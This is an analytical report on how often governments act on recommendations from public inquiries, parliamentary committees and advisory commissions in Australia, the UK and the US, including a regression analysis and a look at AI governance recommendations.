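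The home insulation report had no numbered list of recommendations, so Stark and colleagues had to extract 49 from its chapters. The government's reply listed six "action points" and described them as complete or nearly complete, but only two corresponded directly to recommendations in the report. The reply left out, for example, a recommendation that the Law Reform Commission consider penalties for people who defraud government assistance schemes. A numbered list would have made this omission obvious, though the government could still have rejected the recommendation.

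Numbering recommendations is not enough to get them implemented either. The government replied to 142 of the construction inquiry's recommendations by saying that a forthcoming bill reflected its response. The law that eventually passed contained 43 of them. Former officials said the inquiry had lacked a champion inside the public service, the factor that nine in ten officials had rated highly in the child protection survey.

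### Unwilling governments or impractical advice?

Political scientists have traditionally attributed such failures to governments using inquiries to look active or avoid blame, then ignoring or reinterpreting advice they dislike. The construction and home insulation cases fit this account well. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same federal institutions implemented every equine influenza recommendation.

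*Left on the shelf* (Alastair Stark, 2020) tested the traditional account on inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and found other reasons why recommendations fail. Stark had earlier described Australian cases in which a government handed a difficult recommendation to a third party to work out the details. Sometimes the recommendation was then implemented, and sometimes it went no further. A further review can turn a general idea into a workable plan, but it also gives a reluctant government time to let the matter drop. We often cannot tell which is happening until years later.

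In *What gets done and why*, a study of eleven inquiries, Stutz (2008) argued more optimistically that governments will implement even recommendations for systemic change under the right conditions. Judges running inquiries sometimes tested possible recommendations with governments and other interested parties before publishing them. Stutz also doubted that inquiries help governments bury an issue, since hearings can put it at the top of the news.

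Such testing may remove impractical ideas or merely unwelcome ones. The same ambiguity arises when ANAO auditors show proposed recommendations to agencies. Comparing the drafts with the final recommendations would at least show what the judges dropped.

Monash Lens' *How royal commissions can have more influence and deliver value outcomes* (2020) describes three landmark royal commissions, chosen because they led to significant policy change. All three told a persuasive story, mobilised supporters and took care to write recommendations that governments could implement. Unsuccessful commissions may have done the same things, so research on successful inquiries alone can't show what predicts implementation.

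### Britain's attempt to reform its inquiries

In 2014 the British government accepted 19 of the 33 reforms to public inquiries that a House of Lords committee had proposed, but a decade later it had implemented none of them. Disagreement cannot easily explain this, because the government had said it agreed. It also knew that it was expected to act. The committee was temporary, so it could not keep pressing the government. Inquiry procedure also gets much less public attention than the disasters that inquiries investigate.

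The next Lords committee to examine the subject, in 2024, made nine recommendations and asked for less than its predecessor. As Ireton notes, it dropped the earlier call for a legal duty on public bodies to respond. It proposed instead that a new parliamentary committee monitor responses. It also repeated the 2014 request that the government answer each inquiry within three months.

The government accepted six of the nine recommendations in February 2025, according to 2 Hare Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers. One of the six was only that ministers consider an inquiry's legal basis and chair case by case, which takes almost no effort. The government preferred a six-month limit for its replies and promised guidance on responding to inquiries. By September 2025 it had not published that guidance, and the proposed parliamentary committee did not exist. The acceptance rate had risen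 from 58% to 67%, but the second figure means little because it covers only nine recommendations.

The wider British record is also poor, although the available counts measure different things. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, examined the 68 public inquiries held since 1990, which had cost at least £639 million. It found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six, according to the trade news site IFSEC Global. One in seven inquiries had taken at least five years to report. The follow-up figure measures how often Parliament checked, not how many recommendations governments carried out.

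A more direct count comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is investigating how a nurse was able to murder babies at an English hospital. Its staff reviewed the recommendations of 29 earlier inquiries. *Public inquiries* (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), a report for the same think tank, says that recipients had adopted 302 of the more than 1,400 recommendations, or at most 22%. That is less than half the Australian child protection figure, but the two studies covered different subjects and used different methods. The Thirlwall review concentrated on healthcare, where, according to Ireton, providers receive uncoordinated and sometimes contradictory recommendations from many bodies.

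The large number of recommendations may be part of the problem. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries* cites an Institute for Government count of 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries between 1990 and 2024, an average of 59 each. One interviewee in the Australian child protection study suggested a maximum of 50. No study cited here has tested whether making fewer recommendations would lead to more action or only raise the percentage implemented.

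McKee and colleagues observe that long inquiries also tend to outlast the ministers who set them up. During the inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers, and seven ministers ran the responsible department.

### Who checks after an inquiry closes

Britain has expanded its tracking of inquiry recommendations since 2024. The Grenfell inquiry asked the government to keep a public record of them, and a first version appeared in July 2025. The government plans to update the record quarterly once it is complete. In December 2025 McKee and colleagues found that it still lacked a comprehensive list of past recommendations and linked to inquiry reports or, for four inquiries, to a page showing progress. The record also omits replies from organisations outside central government, even though inquiries often address recommendations to them.

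Some inquiries have followed up their own recommendations. The Manchester Arena Inquiry, which examined a 2017 terrorist bombing, made some recommendations before it finished. It asked for written progress reports after about three months and formal witness statements about three months after that, then questioned some of the witnesses in public. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the Infected Blood Inquiry, kept it open after its final report to monitor the government's response. He could do this because the inquiry's terms of reference covered the adequacy of government responses, which most inquiries' terms do not.

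The Infected Blood Inquiry also asked a permanent House of Commons committee to examine what the government did with the inquiry's recommendations. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a June 2026 hearing for such an examination. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has arranged for the UK and devolved governments to publish progress updates every May and November, starting in November 2026. The Covid-19 inquiry also announces publicly when it sends a third letter to an organisation that has not replied.

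After an inquiry into a failed green energy subsidy in Northern Ireland, the region's public auditors began independently monitoring the inquiry's recommendations. Civil Service World's *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change* describes how they used their right of access to departments to demand evidence. One of the auditors' biggest difficulties was getting past the departments' self-assessments.

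Australia's independent monitors have the best reported results. Ireton reports that all accepted recommendations were implemented after some of the monitored inquiries. The first monitor, after the 2009 Victorian bushfires, had a team of four who dealt directly with a senior official in each responsible agency. If an agency fell behind, the monitor gave it a chance to correct the problem before criticising it in a report to Parliament.

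That figure leaves out any recommendations that governments refused, and some of the evidence comes from a former monitor. A government that agrees to outside inspection also probably already intends to act, which creates a selection effect. Even so, *Reforming the UK Public Inquiry Process* (Ireton, 2025) recommends that Britain combine public tracking with independent scrutiny.

Tracking can also raise a measured implementation rate without changing what anyone does. In the child protection study, governments that had tracked recommendations could describe their progress and its limits, but when governments lacked such records, the researchers more often could not determine whether recommendations had been implemented. Any comparison of tracked and untracked recommendations should therefore report the undetermined cases separately.

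### Coroners and the duty to reply

Coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, also recommend ways to prevent further deaths. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Coroners Act 2008 requires public bodies that receive these recommendations to reply in writing within three months, and requires the coroner to publish the replies online. Recipients of a British inquiry's recommendations have no such duty to reply.

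A duty to reply makes it harder for recipients to stay silent and helps researchers and bereaved families learn what they have decided, but it doesn't guarantee a clear answer. The Australian royal commission legally compelled governments to respond about the 288 recommendations, yet their statements on implementation were missing or unclear in more than a quarter of cases. A useful duty would specify what the reply must contain, including whether the recipient accepts the recommendation, what it will do and by when.

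While it was running, Britain's Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse came close to imposing a duty to respond to its recommendations. It asked institutions to publish a plan within six months of each one. If they did not, it sent formal requests and could then demand witness statements, with criminal penalties for refusal. These powers ended with the inquiry. Its chair, Alexis Jay, proposed a small independent group to continue the monitoring, but the government did not answer.

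Coroners in England can also require a reply, but this may achieve little. A fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009. In 2013 the coroner asked the responsible minister to clarify the official guidance on fire safety in buildings. The minister replied within the legal time limit and promised a new edition of the guidance by 2017. It had not appeared when a fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people in June 2017. According to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*, the Lords committee heard that the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the changes recommended after Lakanal House had been made.

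## UK parliamentary committees

Most House of Commons committees last for a whole parliament, so unlike public inquiries they can return to a subject after reporting on it. They also make many recommendations and receive written replies to most of them. This has allowed researchers to test statistically which kinds of recommendation governments accept.

### From report to reply

*Post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament* (Caygill, 2021) describes how a committee inquiry usually proceeds. The committee chooses a subject, gathers written evidence and questions witnesses. Its staff draft a report, and the members work through it until they agree, normally by consensus. The committee publishes the report and sends a copy to the responsible government department, which is expected by convention to reply within two months, though the deadline has no legal force.

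Few committees check what departments do about their recommendations. Philip Davies, an MP and former member of the Commons culture committee, said members are tired of an issue by the time they finish the report. The committee's former clerk described sometimes responding to a poor government reply with "magisterial silence", because the government usually wins an argument. In the House of Lords, a permanent committee follows up the priority recommendations of temporary committees after they dissolve.

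### 504 requests, graded by size

Post-legislative scrutiny means checking whether an existing law works as Parliament intended. In *A critical analysis of post-legislative scrutiny in the UK Parliament*, Caygill (2019) examined the recommendations from all 20 full post-legislative inquiries between 2005 and 2017. He split up any recommendation that asked for several things, which gave 504 requests in total, and coded each by type, by the strength of the action it called for and by the government's reply.

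Strength in this sense is close to what earlier sections called the size of the ask. For example, a Lords committee asked ministers to bring into force a long-dormant section of the Equality Act on disabled people's use of taxis. That would count as lower medium action because Parliament had already passed the law, whereas a request for a new law would count as large action.

| Strength of action | Typical request | Number | Accepted at least in part | Rejected at least in part | Unclear or no reply |
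|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Endorse current policy | 11 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Small | Publish information, issue guidance, hold a review | 194 | 53% | 23% | 24% |
| Lower medium | Run a pilot, add money or training | 86 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Mid-range | Change policy or regulations | 158 | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| Upper medium | Substantially amend an Act | 48 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Large | Repeal an Act or pass a new one | 7 | 0% | 86% | 14% |

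Overall, the government accepted 39% of the requests at least in part, rejected 36% and did not reply to 10%. The acceptance rate falls at every step of the scale. The bottom row covers only seven requests, but the rate had already fallen from 53% for small actions to 17% for upper medium ones.

Acceptance rates also varied by type of request. The government accepted 61% of requests for guidance and 56% of requests to disclose information, but only 20% of requests for changes relating to legislation. It accepted 53% of requests for money or other resources, which is surprising if cost is the main obstacle, though there were only 13 of these requests and some may have been cheap.

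The number of recommendations in a report seems to have mattered less. Lords committees averaged 41 requests per report and Commons committees 19, yet the government accepted 42% of the Lords requests and 38% of the Commons ones, or about 17 and seven per report. These figures give no support to the idea that long lists make governments less likely to accept requests, though the comparison is not a clean test because the Lords committees examined different Acts and had more time for each inquiry.

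### What the regression found

Simple percentages cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. Requests for guidance are usually small, for example, so they might succeed because they concern guidance or because they are small. Caygill tried to separate such effects with an ordinal logistic regression, a method for outcomes that fall into ordered categories, in this case five kinds of reply from outright rejection to outright acceptance. It estimates how each feature changes the odds of a more favourable reply when the other features in the model stay the same.

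The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. For any boundary *k* between two neighbouring categories, the model is:

log(odds of a reply above boundary *k*) = *a*ₖ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the recommendation, the committee or the law under review, and each *b* is that feature's coefficient. The *a*ₖ terms allow for some categories being more common than others. The model assumes that a feature has the same effect at every boundary. When a feature rises by one unit, the odds are multiplied by *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its coefficient.

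The table gives the coefficients from the thesis, with the multipliers calculated from them. The model covers the 452 requests that received a reply.

| Feature | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, per step | −0.564 (0.104) | 0.57 | Yes |
| Chair from an opposition party | −0.558 (0.234) | 0.57 | Yes |
| Joint committee of both Houses | −1.019 (0.367) | 0.36 | Yes |
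| Public administration committee | 0.863 (0.292) | 2.37 | Yes |
| Environment committee | −0.437 (0.161) | 0.65 | Yes |
| Justice committee | −0.338 (0.232) | 0.71 | No |
| Asks for action on legislation | −0.506 (0.447) | 0.60 | No |
| Asks for research or a review | −0.471 (0.354) | 0.62 | No |
| Asks for a change of policy or procedure | −0.457 (0.361) | 0.63 | No |
| Asks for guidance | −0.228 (0.331) | 0.80 | No |
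| Asks for resources or funding | −0.035 (0.836) | 0.97 | No |
| Asks for disclosure | 0.129 (0.538) | 1.14 | No |
| Original bill was contentious | −0.024 (0.452) | 0.98 | No |
| Government defeats on the bill in the Lords | −0.012 (0.025) | 0.99 | No |
| Commons committee sittings on the bill | 0.040 (0.032) | 1.04 | No |
| Bill passed in the rush before an election | 0.376 (0.223) | 1.46 | No |

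Each step up the strength scale cut the odds of a better reply by about 43%, which means multiplying them by about 0.57. A request with a 50% chance of at least partial acceptance would have about a 36% chance if one step stronger, and 24% if two steps stronger. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.70 for the multiplier, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

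No type of request had a significant effect once the model included strength. This suggests that guidance did well in the simple percentages largely because it asks for little. However, the model could not cleanly separate type from strength, because Caygill's definition of small action includes requests for guidance and disclosure. The standard errors were also large, so the study could have missed sizeable effects.

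The results for particular committees are weaker than they look. Only one inquiry came from a joint committee, and it dealt with terrorism legislation, which governments may resist changing no matter which committee asks. Recommendations in the same report share a minister, a subject and political circumstances, so 452 requests from 20 reports provide less information about committees than 452 independent cases would.

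*An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, a journal version of the research, uses a slightly different set of features. Strength and opposition chairs were again significant at the 5% level, while joint committees and the number of committee sittings were significant only at the 10% level. Strength was the most clearly significant feature in both versions, and its effect also appeared when Caygill extended the data to 23 inquiries and 573 requests. In that larger set, the government accepted 55% of the small requests and none of the large ones.

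The study provides little evidence on the four suspected predictors. Caygill did not code specificity, although he found some recommendations so unclear that he struggled to tell what the committee wanted. Nearly all the recommendations went to central government or its agencies, and he did not compare tracked recommendations with untracked ones. The closest measure to political salience was whether the original bill had been contentious, which Caygill judged from votes and party rebellions in the Commons. Those disputes usually took place years before the government replied to the committee, so they are a poor guide to public attention at the time of the decision.

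### Acceptance and implementation

Caygill measured what the government said in its replies, not what it later did. His top category, full acceptance, also includes requests that the government claimed were already in progress. The NTSB would classify many such cases separately.

In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees*, Benton and Russell (2013) coded recommendations made by seven Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010 and tracked their outcomes. They also interviewed 56 committee members, staff and civil servants. According to *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, they found that the government formally accepted 40% of the recommendations clearly aimed at it, and that about 44% of those whose outcome they could measure were eventually implemented.

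The two rates have different denominators, so the gap between them does not mean that implementation exceeded acceptance. Governments also sometimes adopt a recommendation after rejecting it, so the overall rates could be similar even if many government replies did not predict the outcome.

Benton and Russell also found that the government was more likely to reject recommendations that called for stronger action, and more likely to accept those asking for disclosure or guidance. About 40% of the recommendations in their sample called for little or no action, close to Caygill's 41%, even though Benton and Russell covered committees' ordinary work and Caygill covered reviews of particular laws.

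Benton and Russell found that committees with opposition chairs were more successful in getting recommendations implemented, and suggested that these chairs might work harder to build consensus. Caygill expected the same result but found that the government was less likely to accept recommendations from these committees. The findings may differ because one study measured implementation and the other acceptance, or because they covered different kinds of inquiry. In either case, the chair's party is not a reliable predictor.

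### Do committees ask for what they expect to get?

Only seven of the 504 requests Caygill studied called for large action, which fits the suspicion that committees ask for little to succeed more often. Clerks told Caygill that committees sometimes consider the likely reply, but make a recommendation anyway if they think it is important enough.

The clerks also gave less strategic explanations. Members may settle for a weaker recommendation because a unanimous report carries more weight, or ask for a review because they lack the evidence to demand a change. Some of the laws may have needed only modest changes. Clerks in the Lords said most inquiries had found problems with how officials applied the law rather than with the law itself.

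If committees make large requests only when they think the government is persuadable, the regression understates the effect of a request's size. If they save large requests for departments that have already resisted milder ones, the regression overstates it, because some of the apparent effect comes from those departments' reluctance. We cannot tell from the data which happens more often.

The strength grades also depend on judgement. Caygill coded each request twice, and his supervisors checked seven of the 20 reports without seeing his codes. But he read both the requests and the replies, so the outcomes could have influenced his grades. The scale measures the kind of action rather than its cost, so a minor new law would receive a higher grade than a policy change that costs more.

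### The Commons committee's AI recommendations

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023), set out twelve challenges for policymakers, including bias, privacy, copyright, liability and employment. The government replied eleven weeks later. It said it was setting up a central team to deal with AI risk, according to *AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows.

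The final report followed on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. In its press release, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee said that its recommendations applied to whoever won. It supported the existing approach, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own sector. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists these among the main recommendations to the government:

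- address the twelve challenges from the interim report
- increase public trust in AI
- publish the results of its analysis of gaps in regulators' powers
- introduce legislation if the existing approach appears insufficient, learning from other countries and clarifying who is liable for harmful uses of AI

Publishing the analysis is a small, specific request. Legislation would count as large action on Caygill's scale, but the committee set no deadline and did not define "insufficient". On the scale in the first section, the recommendation on legislation would score 0 for specificity and 2 for the size of the request.

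The government published its reply to the final report on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report came out, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). By then, Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report on* (2025) reports that the new government agreed that AI-specific legislation was needed. It promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and to help regulators develop guidance for their own sectors. In a letter that month, it also committed to putting the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models, on a statutory footing.

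The government had therefore agreed to the largest request on the list, the kind that, judging by Caygill's results, it would usually refuse. The committee probably had little influence on this decision. Labour's election manifesto, published about two weeks after the committee's report, had promised binding regulation of the same companies, and Labour is unlikely to have developed that policy in two weeks. Agreeing to consult is also much easier than passing a law, and the government gave no date beyond "shortly".

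These replies show what the government had promised by January 2025, but not what it had done by late 2026. A consultation or draft bill would be progress towards the promise, but only an Act of Parliament would fulfil it. The committee's recommendation is harder to score. The committee asked for legislation only if the existing approach appeared insufficient, so a government could pass no AI law and still claim to have followed its advice.

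## Three commissions: the September 11 attacks, national-security AI and the United Nations

Caygill had no good measure of public attention at the time a government replied to a committee. Research on US advisory commissions comes closer to having one, because presidents and Congress create some commissions after disasters and others in quiet times. A commission is a temporary panel, usually of former officials and outside experts, that studies one subject, reports and disbands. Like a public inquiry, it can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations.

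The 9/11 Commission followed terrorist attacks that killed 2,977 people. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2021, was not prompted by a disaster, but it wrote many of its proposals as draft laws. A United Nations advisory body on AI reported in 2024, when AI was constantly in the news, but it had to persuade 193 governments.

### Commissions formed in a crisis

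The political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 US national-security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006 in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*. He called a panel a crisis commission if a president or Congress created it in response to a disaster or scandal, and an agenda commission if they created it to advance a policy goal without such an event. Tama used the triggering event as a proxy for political pressure, which is hard to measure directly. Commissions can therefore be classified without knowing their results, but attention may fade between the event and the report.

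Tama measured commissions' influence in two ways, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of scholars' reviews with his reply. He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main proposals, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 to 5.

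Adoption in this sense falls between acceptance and implementation. A proposal counts as adopted once it becomes law or official policy, even if agencies never carry it out properly. Tama chose this standard because a commission has usually disbanded by the time agencies act. Amy Zegart, who counted only implemented proposals, found that intelligence commissions had achieved very little in the 1990s. Tama thinks their findings differ partly because her standard was stricter and partly because few commissions in the period she studied followed a major crisis.

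The government took up about half of the recommendations from crisis commissions and about 31% of those from commissions without a crisis, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. The averages come from Tama's book, but FDD describes the first group's recommendations as "implemented" and the second group's as "fully adopted". FDD also doesn't make clear whether the first figure covers all crisis commissions or only those that the executive branch created. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

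The interview ratings are weaker evidence. Tama had between two and 20 interviews per commission, with a median of six. One reviewer, Loch Johnson, pointed out that a commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, above the median of 2.95, although the government had adopted none of its main proposals after about 18 months. Johnson was not a neutral critic, because he had worked for a commission that scored lower. Still, his example shows that participants' impressions can differ from what the government adopts.

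Tama also found that commissions did better when the executive branch created them and when their mandate was narrow. He suggests that presidents can appoint a panel faster than Congress can, while public pressure is still strong. There may also be a selection effect, because officials who create a commission may already want what it will recommend. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, reportedly sponsored an inquiry into the 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he favoured. Commissions with narrow mandates often ask less of fewer people, which may partly explain why they did better.

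The effect of unanimity is harder to assess. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama (2011) notes that more than two-thirds of the commissions issued unanimous reports, and he argues that politicians take agreement between Republicans and Democrats as a sign that a proposal is safe to support. But he did not set out to test unanimity in *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011), where his three hypotheses concerned crises, executive origin and narrow mandates. Commissioners can also reach agreement by dropping their most demanding proposals, as British MPs sometimes do. Congress did not adopt the plan of a 2010 commission on the federal debt, which only 11 of its 18 members backed. But the plan would have raised taxes and cut spending, so it might have failed even with all 18 votes.

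A crisis does not guarantee adoption either. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed a commission on civil disorder, led by Otto Kerner. The commission blamed white institutions for the conditions in Black neighbourhoods, and its report sold more than two million copies. According to Tama, the report led to no significant change in policy.

### The same proposal before and after September 11

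In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that terrorists would probably attack the United States on its own soil within 25 years, and proposed a national agency for homeland security. Neither President George W. Bush nor Vice President Dick Cheney accepted a briefing on the report, and the *New York Times* ran no article about its warnings at the time.

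The September 11 attacks came eight months later. Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined about 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

This case is one of the best available tests of salience, because public attention changed enormously while the proposal, the president and the country stayed the same. The request was also very large, so a crisis can sometimes overcome the resistance large requests usually meet. But as with helicopter Route 4 in Washington, the disaster also proved that the danger was real, and we cannot separate the effect of that proof from the effect of greater public attention.

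Hart and Rudman's commission did not follow a crisis, but Congress adopted its main proposal within Tama's two-year limit because of a later crisis. Cases like this raise the adoption rate of agenda commissions in Tama's averages, which makes crises look less important than they are.

### The 9/11 Commission's 41 recommendations

Congress created the 9/11 Commission and gave it a broad mandate. Tama's theory would predict a modest impact from both features, but the commission's rating of 4.61 was the highest of all 51. Its five Republicans and five Democrats published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations in July 2004, less than four months before a presidential election.

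The commission had found that intelligence agencies failed to share information that might have exposed the plot. It proposed a single director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies, and a national counterterrorism centre to combine their analysis and plan joint operations. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes until strong public support led them to change their position. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December.

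The idea of a national intelligence director dated back at least to a 1971 report, but Congress did not create the post until 33 years later. After the Defense Department objected, lawmakers gave the director less control over budgets and staff than the commission wanted. They let the counterterrorism centre assign responsibilities to other agencies but barred it from directing operations. In 2011 the commission's two leaders still called the director's authority over budgets and personnel "lamentably ambiguous", as the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) recounts.

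The commissioners kept campaigning with private money after their mandate ended. In December 2005 they graded the government on every recommendation, in the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005). Counting the grades by area gives this result:

| Area | Recommendations | A or B | C | D or F | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security and emergency response | 14 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
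| Institutions of government | 14 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Foreign policy and nonproliferation | 13 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **All** | **41** | **13** | **9** | **17** | **2** |

Seventeen months after the report, the government had earned at least a B-minus on 32% of the recommendations, even though this commission received the most intense public attention of the three. Its highest grade, a single A-minus, was for action against terrorist financing.

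The grades warrant some caution. Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, complained that the former commissioners offered no analysis to support their grades and no longer had access to secret documents or sworn testimony. He also argued that a grade for something as loosely defined as supporting reform in Saudi Arabia meant almost nothing. The commissioners sometimes graded results instead of actions. For example, they gave a C for defining America's message abroad partly because opinion of the United States in the Middle East remained very poor.

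The homeland security recommendations got worse grades than the vaguer ones on foreign policy, which suggests that vagueness was not the main obstacle. Many of the homeland security proposals needed equipment, money or new systems. The commissioners blamed inadequate funding for slow progress on screening luggage, for example. But vague recommendations are easier to grade generously, so the comparison does not show that specificity is useless.

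By 2011 the picture looked much better. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tenth Anniversary Report Card* listed nine of the 41 recommendations as unfinished, and the former commissioner John Lehman told The Washington Times (2011) that the government had implemented the other 32 "to some degree". That is 78%, but it can't be compared directly with the 32% from 2005, because "to some degree" is a much lower standard than a B-minus. Including the C grades would raise the 2005 figure to 54%.

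Individual recommendations show more clearly how long action took and whether it lasted:

- Declassifying the total intelligence budget received an F in 2005. Congress required disclosure in 2007, and the first figure appeared that autumn. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee found no significant cost to national security.
- The biometric system for recording travellers' arrivals and departures received a B in 2005. It was still incomplete for departures by land and sea in the status table that the House committee published in 2026.
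- The government had not staffed a new privacy and civil liberties board by 2005, and the Senate had still not confirmed two nominees in 2011, according to Defense Daily. The board had a chairman by 2014.
- Congress created a centre to track weapons of mass destruction in 2004 and later gave it responsibility for biological threats. In August 2025 the intelligence director's office sharply reduced it and moved its functions elsewhere.

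An agency's opposition did not always prevent a change. The 9/11 Commission wanted the Defense Department to take over the CIA's paramilitary operations. Bush asked both agencies for their views, both objected, and neither Bush nor Congress made the change. But Bush imposed a 2005 proposal to put parts of the FBI under the intelligence director's budgetary authority, even though the FBI director opposed it.

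The 2005 proposal came from the Robb-Silberman Commission, which Bush had appointed after US forces failed to find the weapons of mass destruction that intelligence agencies had reported in Iraq. Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would implement each of the commission's 74 proposals. His homeland security adviser, Frances Fragos Townsend, then met with them often and pressed them on the proposals they resisted. Officials from the FBI and the Justice Department told Tama that the main changes would not have happened otherwise. Townsend could do more than the independent monitors in Australia because she spoke for the president, who could overrule the agencies.

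### Reforming Congress

The 9/11 Commission's least successful recommendation was that Congress drastically cut the number of committees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the department reported to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, each able to demand hearings and documents. By 2014 the number had risen to 92, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (2014). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *9/11 Commission members warn of emerging threats in new report* called the proposed cut the only major recommendation that nobody had acted on.

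The commission also wanted Congress to strengthen its oversight of the intelligence agencies. In Congress, one set of committees authorises programmes and another funds them. The commission proposed either a joint intelligence committee of both chambers or, in each chamber, a single committee with both powers. Congress did neither, but the Senate followed two of the commission's other recommendations by ending term limits on its intelligence committee and creating an oversight subcommittee. The Senate also voted to create an intelligence subcommittee of its Appropriations Committee but never did so. In 2007 the House created a panel to connect the two kinds of committee, but disbanded it four years later.

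These recommendations came from the same commission as the proposal for an intelligence director and received the same public attention and follow-up. They were addressed to Congress, which could act on its own authority, and they would have cost little money. The obvious difference is that Congress would have had to take power from its own members instead of reorganising executive agencies. The commission had predicted this difficulty, writing that committee assignments matter to members almost as much as the map of their districts.

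This is strong evidence that any measure of how much a recommendation demands should include lost power as well as money, and that naming an addressee with the authority to act is not enough if acting would hurt that addressee. The House Intelligence Committee now supports closer alignment between authorising programmes and funding them, but it has an interest in the result, since one version of the reform would give it control of the money.

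### Writing the law in advance

In August 2018 Congress used its annual defence bill to create the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which dealt with cybersecurity, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Neither commission followed a particular disaster. The defence bill is useful to such bodies because Congress passes one every year, so smaller proposals can become law as part of it.

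The Solarium commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020 and turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Four of its members were serving in Congress, and officials from the affected agencies took part in its discussions. Within two years, Congress and the agencies had at least partly implemented 58% of the recommendations. FDD, which now houses the commission's successor project, attributes this success largely to draft legislation and persistent lobbying.

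The commission also had other advantages. Cybersecurity did not divide the parties, and the pandemic disrupted other groups' lobbying, which made the commission's ready-made text more attractive to lawmakers. One of its directors said that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind." Lawmakers may therefore have adopted the proposals because they were already drafted, or because the drafters had removed whatever Congress would refuse.

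Sources disagree even about how much one defence bill included. FDD credits the 2021 defence act with 22 Solarium provisions, while Tama's Good Authority article, *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, gives 25 recommendations. FDD's later figures differ much more. *Recipe for Success* put implementation at three-quarters in October 2025. Less than two weeks later, FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* counted about 35% as fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier, and another 34% as nearly implemented. Together these make 69%, still below three-quarters. The fall from 48% matters more than this discrepancy, because it means that a law or policy can count as a success one year and not the next.

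### The National Security Commission on AI

The AI commission had 15 members and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. It advised on keeping America's lead in AI for national security. It issued recommendations every quarter during 2020, so Congress could include some of them in the 2021 defence act before the final report appeared in March 2021. The final report came with draft legislative text, and the commission spent its remaining months, until October 2021, trying to get more of its proposals into the next defence bill.

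The "over 190 laws" that people often credit to the commission cannot all be Acts of Congress. Congress passes about 350 Acts in a two-year term, on all subjects, so one commission would have been responsible for more than half of a term's legislation. The number might be a count of recommendations or of individual provisions, but those counts would differ because one recommendation can lead to several provisions.

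The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* does not support the figure. In it, executive director Yll Bajraktari thanks members of Congress for working closely with the commission but does not give the number of proposals enacted. The report also came out before Congress had considered most of its proposals. A reliable count would list each recommendation with the section of law that adopted it and whether Congress adopted it fully or in part.

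Some prominent proposals can be traced in this way. They are a selection, so they do not give a success rate.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| **Spending and talent** | |
| Raise non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Funding stayed far below the target |
| Subsidise semiconductor manufacturing in the United States | Congress funded subsidies and a smaller tax credit than proposed in 2022 |
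| Build shared computing and data resources for AI researchers | The 2021 defence act created a planning task force, and a pilot began in 2024 |
| Found a digital academy to train civil servants | Congress did not create it |
| Give permanent residence to foreign graduates with US science doctorates | Congress dropped a similar measure from its 2022 technology law |
| **Testing and safety** | |
| Have the federal standards agency, NIST, develop standards and tools for trustworthy AI | The 2021 defence act ordered a voluntary risk framework, which NIST published in 2023 |
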